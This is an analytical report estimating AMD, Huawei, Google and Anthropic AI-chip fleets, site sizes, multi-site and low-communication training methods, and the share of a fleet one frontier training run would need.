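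*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious than the earlier paper. It says the system is still unproven on substantially larger models and with other ways of dividing the work. It also claims the use of AMD hardware only for the stages before RL. When Zyphra released the 74B preview, it had not finished RL on that model, but said full-scale RL on AMD chips was under way.

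Zyphra's results are weak evidence about the utilisation of a large run. Millidge said that the cluster had processed about 20 trillion tokens, with many uninterrupted runs of 48 hours. If all of those tokens went through a model the size of ZAYA1-8B, the work came to about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which the full cluster would have finished in a day and a half at 35 per cent utilisation. It evidently took much longer, but part of the time may have been on fewer chips, and small models use any chip inefficiently. Anthony and colleagues found that an MI300X needs matrix multiplications of about 200 billion operations each to reach top speed, and those inside ZAYA1's experts are far smaller. A frontier model would use the chips better in this respect.

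Reliability also gets harder with size. If each chip fails as often in a cluster of 126,000 as in one of 1,536, the time between interruptions falls from two days to about 35 minutes. Developers handle this on Nvidia chips by saving the state of the run often and restarting quickly. Nothing about AMD's chips rules out the same approach, but somebody has to build and test it at that size. AMD's own entries in MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, moved from single servers to several servers working together only in June 2026, according to AMD (2026).

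AMD's chips have a much shorter record of large training runs than Google's, and a shorter one than Amazon's, though Meta or Microsoft could have done larger runs on them without saying so. On the public evidence, the Instinct fleet of 2025 had enough chips for a run like Grok 4's, and one company probably owned enough by itself, but that run would have been about a thousand times larger than any known to have worked on AMD chips.

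### The gigawatt contracts

AMD's next customers are placing much larger orders. Anthropic will buy up to 2 gigawatts of the new MI450 series, starting in the first half of 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). In February, Meta announced plans for up to 6 gigawatts, beginning with a custom version of the MI450. OpenAI had signed for 6 gigawatts in October 2025, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. Microsoft is also putting AMD's new racks in its cloud data centres.

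Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, has 864 H100e of Nvidia chips for each megawatt of power for computing equipment. At that rate, a gigawatt supports 0.86 million H100e.

| Capacity | H100e | FLOP in 100 days at 35% | FLOP in 100 days at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 0.86 million | 2.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 2 gigawatts | 1.7 million | 5.2 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
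| 6 gigawatts | 5.2 million | 1.6 × 10^28 | 6.6 × 10^27 |

At 35 per cent utilisation, a single gigawatt could supply twice the compute needed for a 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP run, but at 15 per cent it would fall just short. Anthropic's 2 gigawatts exceed the entire Instinct fleet of 2025.

The table is probably too low, because the MI450 is a newer design than the chips in Abilene. AMD sells it in a rack called Helios, whose 72 GPUs together reach up to 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If the H100e is also based on peak 8-bit speed, a rack counts as about 700 H100e, and each GPU as almost ten. A Helios rack would have to draw more than 800 kilowatts to be as inefficient as Abilene, while a rack of 72 Nvidia B300s needs only about 160 kilowatts by Epoch AI's figures. If Helios needs twice as much as the B300 rack, a gigawatt would support about 2.2 million H100e, and Anthropic's 2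 gigawatts could do 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation, more than the frontier run expected for 2027.

AMD's specifications have overstated its chips' performance before, and a contract for "up to" some amount doesn't guarantee that amount. The gigawatts may also include cooling, which would leave less power for the chips. Still, on either conversion, the contracts change the answer for AMD. They make its fleet several times larger and put large blocks of identical chips in the hands of companies that train frontier models, so the size of the largest holding will matter more and the number of owners less.

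The software may improve too. Anthropic's deal includes work on ROCm, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's programming tools, and SiliconANGLE reports that AMD will use Claude widely to speed up its development. AMD is also investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Both companies therefore have a stake in making large runs work on these chips, although Anthropic could instead use them to serve customers. Helios has 31 terabytes of memory per rack, 50% more than Nvidia's competing system, and this makes it especially well suited to inference and RL.

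Little of this was in place by the end of 2026. Anthropic's first racks had not yet arrived, and AMD doesn't publish unit counts that would show how much of the other orders it had delivered. If AMD kept shipping 226,000 H100e a quarter, its fleet would reach about 2.1 million H100e by the end of the year. If its shipments grew 2.5-fold over the year, in line with the industry as a whole, the fleet would reach about 2.9 million. Both figures are extrapolations. At the larger one, AMD's customers together would hold slightly more than Amazon's Trainium stock, but the chips would still be divided among them.

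### How many Ascend chips Huawei has made

Huawei's total is harder to estimate than AMD's because there is no revenue figure to start from. Epoch AI combines estimates from banks, journalists and research firms. For 2024 it arrives at about 400,000 Ascend 910Bs and 50,000 of the newer 910C, or 180,000 H100e in total. Most sources agree on the number of 910Bs, though the Financial Times reported only half as many.

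For 2025 the sources disagree much more. SemiAnalysis counts mostly 910Cs, while the research firm Bernstein estimates an even split between 910Bs and 910Cs. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs, half of Epoch AI's figure. The US Commerce Department put all Ascend production at 200,000. A 910C is more than twice as fast as a 910B (about 0.77 H100e against 0.34), so total computing power depends almost as much on the mix of chips as on their number.

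| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 0.55 million |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 0.53 million |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 0.39 million |
| Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | 0.07–0.15 million |

Epoch AI leans towards SemiAnalysis's estimate because the work behind it is far more detailed. That is a fair reason, but Bernstein's and the Commerce Department's estimates both fall outside Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for 2025, which runs from 450,000 to 620,000 H100e.

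The Commerce Department may have counted only chips that Huawei could make entirely within China. Until Washington tightened its export controls, Huawei got the processor dies for many Ascends from TSMC in Taiwan and imported their memory. If the department left those chips out, its low figure is a poor guide to how many chips Huawei has already delivered, but it could be a better guide to how many Huawei can make once it has used up its imports.

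The whole stock at the end of 2025 was therefore about 0.7 million H100e on Epoch AI's estimate, or 0.25 to 0.33 million if the Commerce Department's figure covers everything. At 35 per cent utilisation, a run like Grok 4's would take about a quarter of the stock on Epoch AI's estimate and between half and two thirds on the lower one.

No public breakdown of Huawei's Ascend chips by owner seems to exist. Epoch AI assigns them all to Chinese customers as a group, since it has found no evidence of large sales abroad. The Chinese government might find it easier than the US government to make owners pool their chips, but ordering them to share would not move the chips into the same building.

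Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output of 910Cs in 2026. Doubling Bloomberg's own figure of 300,000 would add about 0.46 million H100e and bring the stock to 1.2 million. Doubling Epoch AI's figure of 600,000 would bring the stock to about 1.6 million. The plan depends on memory and dies that Huawei can no longer freely import.

### Training on Ascend

Huawei has a better training record than AMD. *Pangu Ultra*, from April 2025, describes a large dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, trained on Ascend chips. A month later, *Pangu Ultra MoE* reported that a very large mixture-of-experts model, trained on about 6,000 Ascends at 30 per cent utilisation, performed comparably to DeepSeek's R1, a leading Chinese reasoning model.

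That is twice the 15 per cent assumed for poor software and not far below the 35 per cent used for decent software. It also partly answers the doubt about Huawei's rated speeds. But the figure comes from Huawei, whose engineers chose the model's size and shape to suit the chip. A customer with an ordinary model might well do worse.

The number of chips gives a rough idea of the run's size. Over 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation, 6,000 Ascends could do about 5 × 10^24 FLOP if they were 910Bs, or 1.2 × 10^25 if they were 910Cs. That is more than ten times what Zyphra used for ZAYA1-74B, but between a hundredth and a fortieth of Grok 4's run. On the same assumptions, Grok 4's run would need about 250,000 910Cs. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would need 660,000, slightly more than Epoch AI's high estimate of all the 910Cs Huawei had made by the end of 2025.

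Chinese developers may have tried nothing so large on Ascends partly because they can still get Nvidia chips, whose software their engineers already know. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers had bought about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips through official channels, and that smugglers brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e in 2024 and 2025. Together, these at least match the whole Ascend stock and may be almost three times as large.

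## Do the chips have to be in one place?

The total for each fleet includes chips at all sites. A training run can use only chips that exchange results fast enough that they don't sit idle waiting for data, so a million chips spread over twenty sites may be less useful for training than a million on one campus. The difference depends on what the chips exchange and how often.

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and the chips calculate a gradient, which is a list of how far and in which direction to adjust every parameter. Developers split each copy of the model across many chips, because no single chip can hold it, and run many copies in parallel, each on its own share of the batch.

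Splitting one copy of the model across chips requires a very fast network. Chips that hold parts of the same layer must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. In the usual scheme they do this four times per layer in each training step, so a model with 100 layers needs 400 exchanges per step. If each exchange took 10 milliseconds, about the round trip over 1,000 kilometres of fibre, the waiting alone would add four seconds to every step.

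Separate copies of the model need to exchange only their gradients, once per step. This approach, called data parallelism, makes training in several places possible.

### Fast networks inside a pod

*Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes three layers in Google's network. A dedicated network joins the chips within a pod. Another, called Virgo, joins pods within a data centre. A general network called Jupiter connects the chips to storage and ordinary servers, and carries traffic between sites when a run is too big for one site.

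Google's pods are far larger than the equivalent groups of other chips.

| System | Chips on the fast network | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | 30,600 |
| TPUv7 pod | 9,216 | 21,500 |
| AMD Helios rack | 72 | 700 |
| Amazon Trainium3 group | 144 | 180 |
| Nvidia B300 rack | 72 | 180 |
| AMD MI300X server | 8 | 11 |

The TPU 8t row uses half the pod's advertised speed because *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) confirms that the advertised figure is for 4-bit arithmetic.

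A TPUv7 pod consists of 144 blocks of 64 chips, joined by switches that redirect beams of light. *From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025) explains that if a block fails, the switches route around it and bring in a spare. The pod has 1.77 petabytes of memory that its chips can reach directly.

That much memory makes it easier to divide a large model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameter, its gradient and some running averages. A model with 10 trillion parameters would therefore need about 160 terabytes. A TPUv7 pod could hold eleven copies of that model, while a Helios rack, with 31 terabytes, could hold only a fifth of one.

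A developer using Helios would have to spread each copy of the model over at least six racks. The usual method puts successive groups of layers in different racks and passes only intermediate results between them, which the slower network can handle. But some chips sit idle while waiting for work from the previous rack. Mixture-of-experts models are even harder to divide, because the model may send any token to an expert on any chip.

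None of this prevents a frontier run. xAI trained Grok 4 mainly on Nvidia chips in servers of eight. Google would also need more than one pod, because a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the plausible size for 2026, would take about twenty TPUv7 pods 100 days in the base case (16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation). A small fast network requires more engineering time and lowers utilisation somewhat, but the 15 per cent rows in the earlier tables already allow for the lower utilisation.

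A drawback of a large pod is that data may have to pass through many chips to reach its destination. Google arranges its training chips in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, and Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that the longest route among 1,024 chips in this layout is 16 hops. For the TPU 8i, its inference chip, Google chose smaller pods of up to 1,152 chips and a layout that cuts the longest route to seven hops. RL involves a lot of inference, so it may run better on the smaller pods.

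### What Google's network can join

The new network Google announced in April 2026 can connect 134,000 TPU 8ts in a single data centre and more than a million across several sites, according to *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026). It can also connect up to 80,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs in one data centre and 960,000 across sites.

At 3.2 H100e per chip, 134,000 TPU 8ts equal about 430,000 H100e, almost exactly what a 100-day run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP needs. A million TPU 8ts equal 3.2 million H100e, close to the 3.3 million that a 100-day run of 10^28 FLOP needs.

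The million-chip figure is the number of chips that Vahdat and Lohmeyer say the network is designed to connect. They don't mention a training run of that size, and the 8t was not yet available to cloud customers when they wrote.

A million chips across several sites would not work together as closely as 134,000 in one. Virgo can carry 47 petabits per second between the chips in one data centre, or about 0.35 terabits per second for each chip. Inside a pod, each chip has roughly 19 terabits per second, over fifty times as much. Traffic between sites travels over Jupiter, and Google's announcements don't include a speed for those links.

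Failures also become a serious problem at this size, even on a single campus. In synchronised training, one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) simulates the effect, assuming that each chip fails once a year. Among 1.2 million chips, one would fail every 26 seconds.

| Method | Useful time, 150,000 chips | Useful time, 1.2 million chips |
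|---|---|---|
| All chips stop for each failure | 72% | 27% |
| The run continues without the affected chips | 88% | 58% |
| Eight groups that train independently | 98% | 88% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the team chose a harsh failure rate and had only about a thousand real chips. But they suggest that a developer who extended today's methods to a million chips could lose a large part of the added capacity. Dividing the run into loosely connected groups, which a developer would have to do anyway if the chips were far apart, recovers most of that loss.

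### The largest single sites

A developer can avoid long-distance links if one site is large enough. The table lists the five largest sites in Epoch AI's records from late November 2026, the largest Google site, and two smaller sites included to cover Anthropic and Huawei. The last column shows what each site could do in the base case.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Main chips | H100e | FLOP in 100 days |
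|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Nvidia | 1,475,000 | 4.4 × 10^27 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | Nvidia | 1,019,000 | 3.0 × 10^27 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Trainium | 818,000 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Nvidia | 770,000 | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Nvidia | 769,000 | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| Pryor (North) | Google | TPU | 637,000 | 1.9 × 10^27 |
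| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack, for Anthropic | TPU | 293,000 | 8.8 × 10^26 |
| Horinger | Huawei | Ascend | 81,000 | 2.4 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI treats buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometres. It doesn't require a network between them. It expects about 80 per cent of its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true figure for the record-holding sites, and within a factor of 1.5 for the others.

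Google's Pryor site in Oklahoma, like Amazon's New Carlisle site at the centre of Project Rainier, probably has enough chips for a frontier run, but the estimate of Pryor's computing capacity is less reliable. In June, Epoch AI's data put the enlarged site at only 310,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* now gives 637,000 H100e, nearly all of it in a converted warehouse that started running in September.

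The new estimate implies that the warehouse has about 1,900 H100e per megawatt of computing power. Lake Mariner, which uses TPUv7s, has about 1,400, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Yet Epoch AI lists Pryor's chips as v5p and v5e, which are older and much less efficient. If the warehouse contains TPUv7s and is as efficient as Lake Mariner, the whole site has about 465,000 H100e, which is still just enough for 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation.

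Google's fleet was more scattered a year earlier. At the end of 2025, Google's largest site in Epoch AI's data was New Albany, Ohio, with 210,000 H100e, or less than 6 per cent of all TPU capacity. New Albany could have completed a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 80 days, but a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would have taken almost seven months.

Google also had sites in Columbus and Lancaster, in the same part of Ohio. Together the three had about 440,000 H100e, enough for the larger run in 100 days if Google linked them. SemiAnalysis has suggested that Google could connect its Ohio campuses with those in Iowa and Nebraska to train a single model. The two regions are roughly 1,100 kilometres apart, and by June 2026 each had about half a million H100e.

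Even the largest campuses are too small for the runs expected in 2027. A run of 10^28 FLOP in 100 days needs more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. In June, it projected that Google's Goodnight site would reach 2 million H100 equivalents in October 2027 and Meta's Hyperion would reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

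A developer that wants to finish a run of 10^28 FLOP in 100 days during 2027 will probably have to link several sites, whichever make of chip it uses. Colossus 2 alone would be enough if the developer accepted a nine-month run.

### What has to travel between sites

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 trillion parameters at two sites, each with complete copies of the model. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient takes up 20 terabytes, or 160 terabits. To send it in one minute, the developer needs a link of about 2.7 terabits per second.

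That is impractical over an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second, where one exchange would take more than four hours, but easy over dedicated fibre. A pair of long-distance fibres can carry 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, or about 51 terabits per second in total, according to Epoch AI. Four of those channels would be enough. MAREA, a transatlantic cable, can carry 200 terabits per second.

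But a minute may be too long. If the sites exchange gradients at every step and a step takes five seconds, the link has to be much faster.

| Time allowed for one exchange | Speed needed | Fibre pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 2.7 terabits per second | 1 (four channels) |
| 5 seconds | 32 terabits per second | 1 |
| 0.25 seconds | 640 terabits per second | 13 |

A five-second exchange is fast enough if the chips can keep computing during it. If they have to stop and wait, a quarter-second exchange would lengthen the run by 5 per cent. Microsoft has said that the network joining its AI data centres can carry up to 400 terabits per second, which would move the whole gradient in 0.4 seconds.

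Larger batches would make exchanges less frequent, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, processing more text before each adjustment adds little to what the model learns. The best batch size seems to grow roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens, and Epoch AI extrapolates a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a run on about 2,000 trillion tokens.

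Epoch AI applied this reasoning to its design for a ten-gigawatt training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The design spreads the chips over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each training step would take about 4.8 seconds.

1. Each site calculates a gradient from its share of the batch.
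2. The sites pass their gradients around a ring, adding them up on the way. Each link carries an amount of data equal to the size of the model, about 1,150 terabits.
3. At 6 petabits per second this takes about 190 milliseconds. The signal's journey through the fibre adds another 24.
4. Every site makes the same adjustment to its copy of the model and starts the next step.

Even if all computing stops during the exchange, the run takes at most 5 per cent longer. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

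This is a calculation, and nobody has built such a network. A developer would need permits from many authorities, and every long link adds another possible point of failure. Epoch AI expected companies to prefer single campuses as long as they could get enough power for them. But even if the network cost five times as much, it would still be a small part of the budget.

The design also assumes that the entire run is pre-training, which is the hardest case. In RL, separate sites can generate attempts at tasks independently, receiving an updated copy of the model from time to time and sending back mostly text. A run with a lot of RL should therefore lose less from distance than a pure pre-training run.

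### Runs that have used several sites

Several developers have trained models in more than one place. Google used several data centres for its first Gemini model in 2023 and split the training of Gemini 2.5 among neighbouring buildings. In a May 2025 test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

In June 2026 Epoch AI wrote that linking separate campuses for training was still uncommon and that developers had demonstrated it only below frontier scale. GPT-4.5 may be an exception, because it was one of the largest training runs of its time and OpenAI has said that it used several clusters. But OpenAI didn't say how far apart the clusters were, and if they were close together, the case is no different from Gemini 2.5.

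Spending also suggests that large companies expect to train models across distant sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Fibre between data centres has other uses, so the deals don't prove that Microsoft trains frontier models this way.

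### Training with less traffic

A developer without dedicated fibre can make the sites exchange less. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. All sites start with the same parameters. Each then trains alone for a number of steps, H, on its own text. After that, the sites compare how far they have moved:

average change = mean over all sites of (parameters at the last exchange − the site's parameters now)

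A coordinating program treats this average as a gradient, uses it to update the shared parameters and sends them back to the sites. It also carries over some of the previous update, which works better than plain averaging. The sites exchange data once every H steps instead of at every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H.

A later version divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different steps to spread the traffic evenly. With 24 fragments and H = 24, the 10-trillion-parameter model would send about 7 terabits per step instead of 160. If a step takes five seconds, the link needs 1.3 terabits per second, which two channels of one fibre pair can carry.

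The newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also removes the need to wait for every site. The coordinator combines whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down rejoins later with a fresh copy of the parameters.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that, in a simulation with eight data centres, its method cut the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Models actually trained this way averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent with conventional training. Google also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation.

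The runs were tiny by frontier standards. The largest dense model in the team's paper has 9 billion parameters. The longest run trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, while Grok 4's took nearly 17,000 times as much. Links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second would also be far too slow for a frontier model, because one full exchange of the 10-trillion-parameter model would take 9 to 22 hours.

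Lidin and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a larger model, the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B, over the internet with participants who did not have to trust one another. Even if the run used 2 trillion tokens, it took less than 10^24 FLOP, which is less than 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

Decoupled DiLoCo argues that its method improves relative to conventional training as models grow. If that continues, the method would suit frontier models best. But the evidence covers dense models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and smaller tests with mixtures of experts, and a frontier model may have a thousand times as many parameters. The results give good reason to expect further progress, but they are too limited to assume that a run of 10^27 FLOP would work today over low-bandwidth links.

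The method could also help with a weakness of Google's fleet, its mixture of chip generations. The team trained a small model on eight groups of TPUs from two generations. The slowest group was 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the team added random delays on top of that. When every group had to wait for the others, the chips spent 84 per cent of their time on useful work. With Decoupled DiLoCo they spent all their time on it, and the model scored about as well.

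The coordinator had to pause briefly to let slower groups catch up. Without the pause, the average score on image tasks was 25.7 per cent instead of 37.0 per cent.

DiLoCo doesn't depend on TPUs, and AMD has published a tutorial on running it on its MI300 chips. In principle, the method could combine chips from different manufacturers, since the groups exchange only parameters, but the tests here mixed only different generations of TPU.

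### How far to discount a scattered fleet

The discount for distance depends on the size of the run and on who owns the sites. For a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, Amazon's fleet needs no discount, because New Carlisle alone can host the run in the base case. Google can probably host it at Pryor or across linked campuses in Ohio.

A run of 10^28 FLOP in 100 days would need several distant sites. Epoch AI's design loses 5 per cent to exchanges between sites, but real networks will do worse, so 20 per cent is a more cautious allowance. That would raise the requirement from 3.3 million to about 4.2 million H100e, or from 37 to 46 per cent of the 9 million that Google's fleet may have reached by the end of 2026. Poor utilisation would still increase the number of chips needed by far more than distance would.

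The 20 per cent allowance applies only to large sites with fast links and one owner. Many chips are elsewhere. In March 2026 the sites in Epoch AI's records held only about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity. The rest was in smaller data centres or ones Epoch AI had not yet covered. Small groups of chips without dedicated fibre should count for little in a frontier run until somebody shows that low-communication training works at that scale.

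Limiting a run to one site therefore reduces Huawei's usable fleet much more than Google's. At Horinger, the larger of the two Huawei sites in Epoch AI's latest updates, a run like Grok 4's would take about seven months at 35 per cent utilisation and 16 months at 15 per cent. Huawei's customers may have larger sites that Epoch AI has missed, since its records concentrate on the United States. If they don't, a developer would have to link at least three sites of Horinger's size to finish in 100 days.

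AMD's fleet is harder to judge. Epoch AI's summary of the chips in major data centres lists Nvidia, Google and Amazon models but none from AMD. Meta or Microsoft may have large groups of Instinct chips on one campus, but without evidence of that, the total of 1.2 million H100e delivered by the end of 2025 is a poor guide to what one run could have used. The gigawatt contracts should make this easier to judge.

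These discounts describe developers who can choose the most convenient arrangement. A developer hiding a forbidden run would accept a larger loss. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect violators of an agreement banning large runs to spread the work over many small sites, and warn that inspectors might have to monitor groups of as few as 5,000 chips. At one H100e per chip, a run like Grok 4's would need 33 such groups for 100 days in the base case, or 42 with a 20 per cent loss. Over a year, with the same loss, it would need about 12.

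## How much of a fleet can be given to one run?

A fleet large enough for a frontier run is already used for other work. Google rents some of its TPUs to customers, runs search and advertising on others, and gives the rest to Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini. DeepMind divides its share among experiments, training runs and serving finished models to users. One training run therefore gets only part of the laboratory's share, which is itself only part of the company's fleet.

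Google owned about 5 million H100e of all makes at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that DeepMind could use about 1.6 million (90 per cent interval 1.0 to 2.5 million) and that Anthropic, which owned very little of its hardware, could use about 1.2 million (0.8 to 1.7 million). Both figures count chips that were operational and available to the laboratory for research or serving users, even if some were idle at times.

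### How Epoch AI estimated the two laboratories

Epoch AI starts with everything Google owns and narrows it down.

| Quantity | Central estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chips, all makes | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Share of them already running | 69% | 55–88% |
| Share of running chips that goes to Google Cloud | 50% | 45–55% |
| DeepMind's share of the cloud half | 35% | 20–61% |
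| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40–81% |
| DeepMind's capacity | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million |

With the central values, DeepMind gets 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 57 = 46 per cent of about 3.4 million running H100e.

Only the even split between Google Cloud and everything else comes from Google. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said about half of the company's machine-learning computing went to the cloud business in 2025, and Google expected just over half in 2026. She didn't say whether she was measuring electricity, money or chip speed. The split also doesn't separate DeepMind from the rest, because Google Cloud includes the computing that runs Gemini for business customers. Epoch AI thinks running Gemini for those customers took less than 1 million H100e. Anthropic sells more AI to businesses than Google does, and probably had less than 1 million H100e for all its users.

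The evidence for the other half is mostly indirect. In 2025 Google's parent company spent nearly $17 billion on a budget line that is mainly shared AI research, almost as much as OpenAI's whole research budget. DeepMind also pays less per chip-hour than OpenAI does. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for research alone. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took 40 per cent of Google's computing. If half of the total went to the cloud business, only a tenth would be left for the Gemini app, search, advertising and all other internal uses, which seems too little. One of the two shares is probably wrong, or they measure different things.

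The interval for DeepMind is wide mainly because Epoch AI had to guess DeepMind's share of each half. Even with an exact count of running chips, uncertainty about the shares would leave a range of about 1.1 to 2.3 million H100e.

Epoch AI bases its estimate of Anthropic's fleet on power capacity. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI. A rival's figure may be biased, so Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts for Anthropic. It assumes that Trainium2s used slightly more than half of the power and provided about 750 H100e per megawatt, while TPUs and Nvidia chips used the rest and provided about 980. Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet, since its cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's chips may have been cheaper, and much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year.

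Both totals include more than one chip design. On Epoch AI's central assumptions, Anthropic had about 540,000 H100e of Trainium2s and 650,000 H100e of other chips. DeepMind probably relies mostly on TPUs, because Google trains Gemini on them. If DeepMind's mix of chips matched Google's overall, about 1.2 million of its 1.6 million H100e would be TPUs.

### The share that one run takes

A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, a plausible size for 2026, needs about 435,000 H100e for 100 days in the base case (16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation). The table compares the needs of this run and one the size of Grok 4's with the capacity available at the end of 2025.

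| Capacity | H100e | 5 × 10^26 FLOP at 35% | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP at 35% | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All delivered TPUs | 3.8 million | 4% | 11% | 27% |
| DeepMind, central estimate | 1.58 million | 11% | 27% | 64% |
| DeepMind, low estimate | 1.0 million | 17% | 43% | all of it |
| All Trainium2s | 0.92 million | 18% | 47% | more than all |
| Anthropic's Trainium2s | 0.54 million | 31% | 81% | more than all |

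The larger run takes 11 per cent of the TPU fleet but 27 per cent of the capacity DeepMind can use, or 37 per cent if a quarter of that capacity is in GPUs. That is a large but possible commitment. Anthropic would have had to commit four fifths of its Trainium2s.

Past runs suggest how much of a fleet laboratories will give to one run. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, on 32,000 H100s. That was about an eighth of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates Meta's AI laboratory had at the end of 2024. If xAI spread Grok 4's estimated chip-hours over 100 days, it used about half of the 200,000 Nvidia chips that its Colossus 1 data centre had by February 2025. DeepMind's 27 per cent lies between the two.

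Anthropic's 81 per cent is well outside that range, although the same run would take only 37 per cent of its capacity across all makes. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia or AMD chips across its suppliers, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, so it could move Claude's users to other chips and keep Trainium for training. But roughly a tenth of its computing in 2025 ran Claude on platforms operated by its cloud suppliers, where it may not control the chips.

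Meta's AMD fleet leaves less margin. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 458,000 H100e of AMD Instinct chips at the end of 2025. If three quarters were running and Meta's AI laboratory had half of those, as Epoch AI assumes for Meta's chips in general, the laboratory had about 176,000 H100e. A run like Grok 4's would take nearly all of them. For a larger run, Meta would have to take chips from the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

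A run also needs chips that are close together or well connected, so they are harder to free than the percentages suggest. In late 2026, 435,000 H100e would be 68 per cent of Google's estimated capacity at Pryor, its largest site, and 53 per cent of Amazon's at New Carlisle. Most of the other work at either site would have to move or stop.

### Research, final runs and users

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and gave research a larger share in 2024. Research here covers all development work. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only 9.6 per cent of this went to final training runs, which produce the released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released.

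They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 12.3 per cent of spending on research computing at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

A run that uses a small share of a fleet's annual capacity can still need a large share of the fleet for a few months. If a run takes 27 per cent of DeepMind's capacity for 100 days, it uses 7.5 per cent of its annual capacity. OpenAI's final runs accounted for about 7 per cent of its total computing bill in 2024. By that comparison, the run would not take an unusual share of DeepMind's annual computing, provided DeepMind could concentrate the work in 100 days. The same run on Trainium2s would use 13 per cent of that fleet's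 annual capacity.

Anthropic gives research a larger share of its computing than OpenAI does. In 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and about $2.7 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on computing, with most going to research and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), which covers the prospectus Anthropic published that October.

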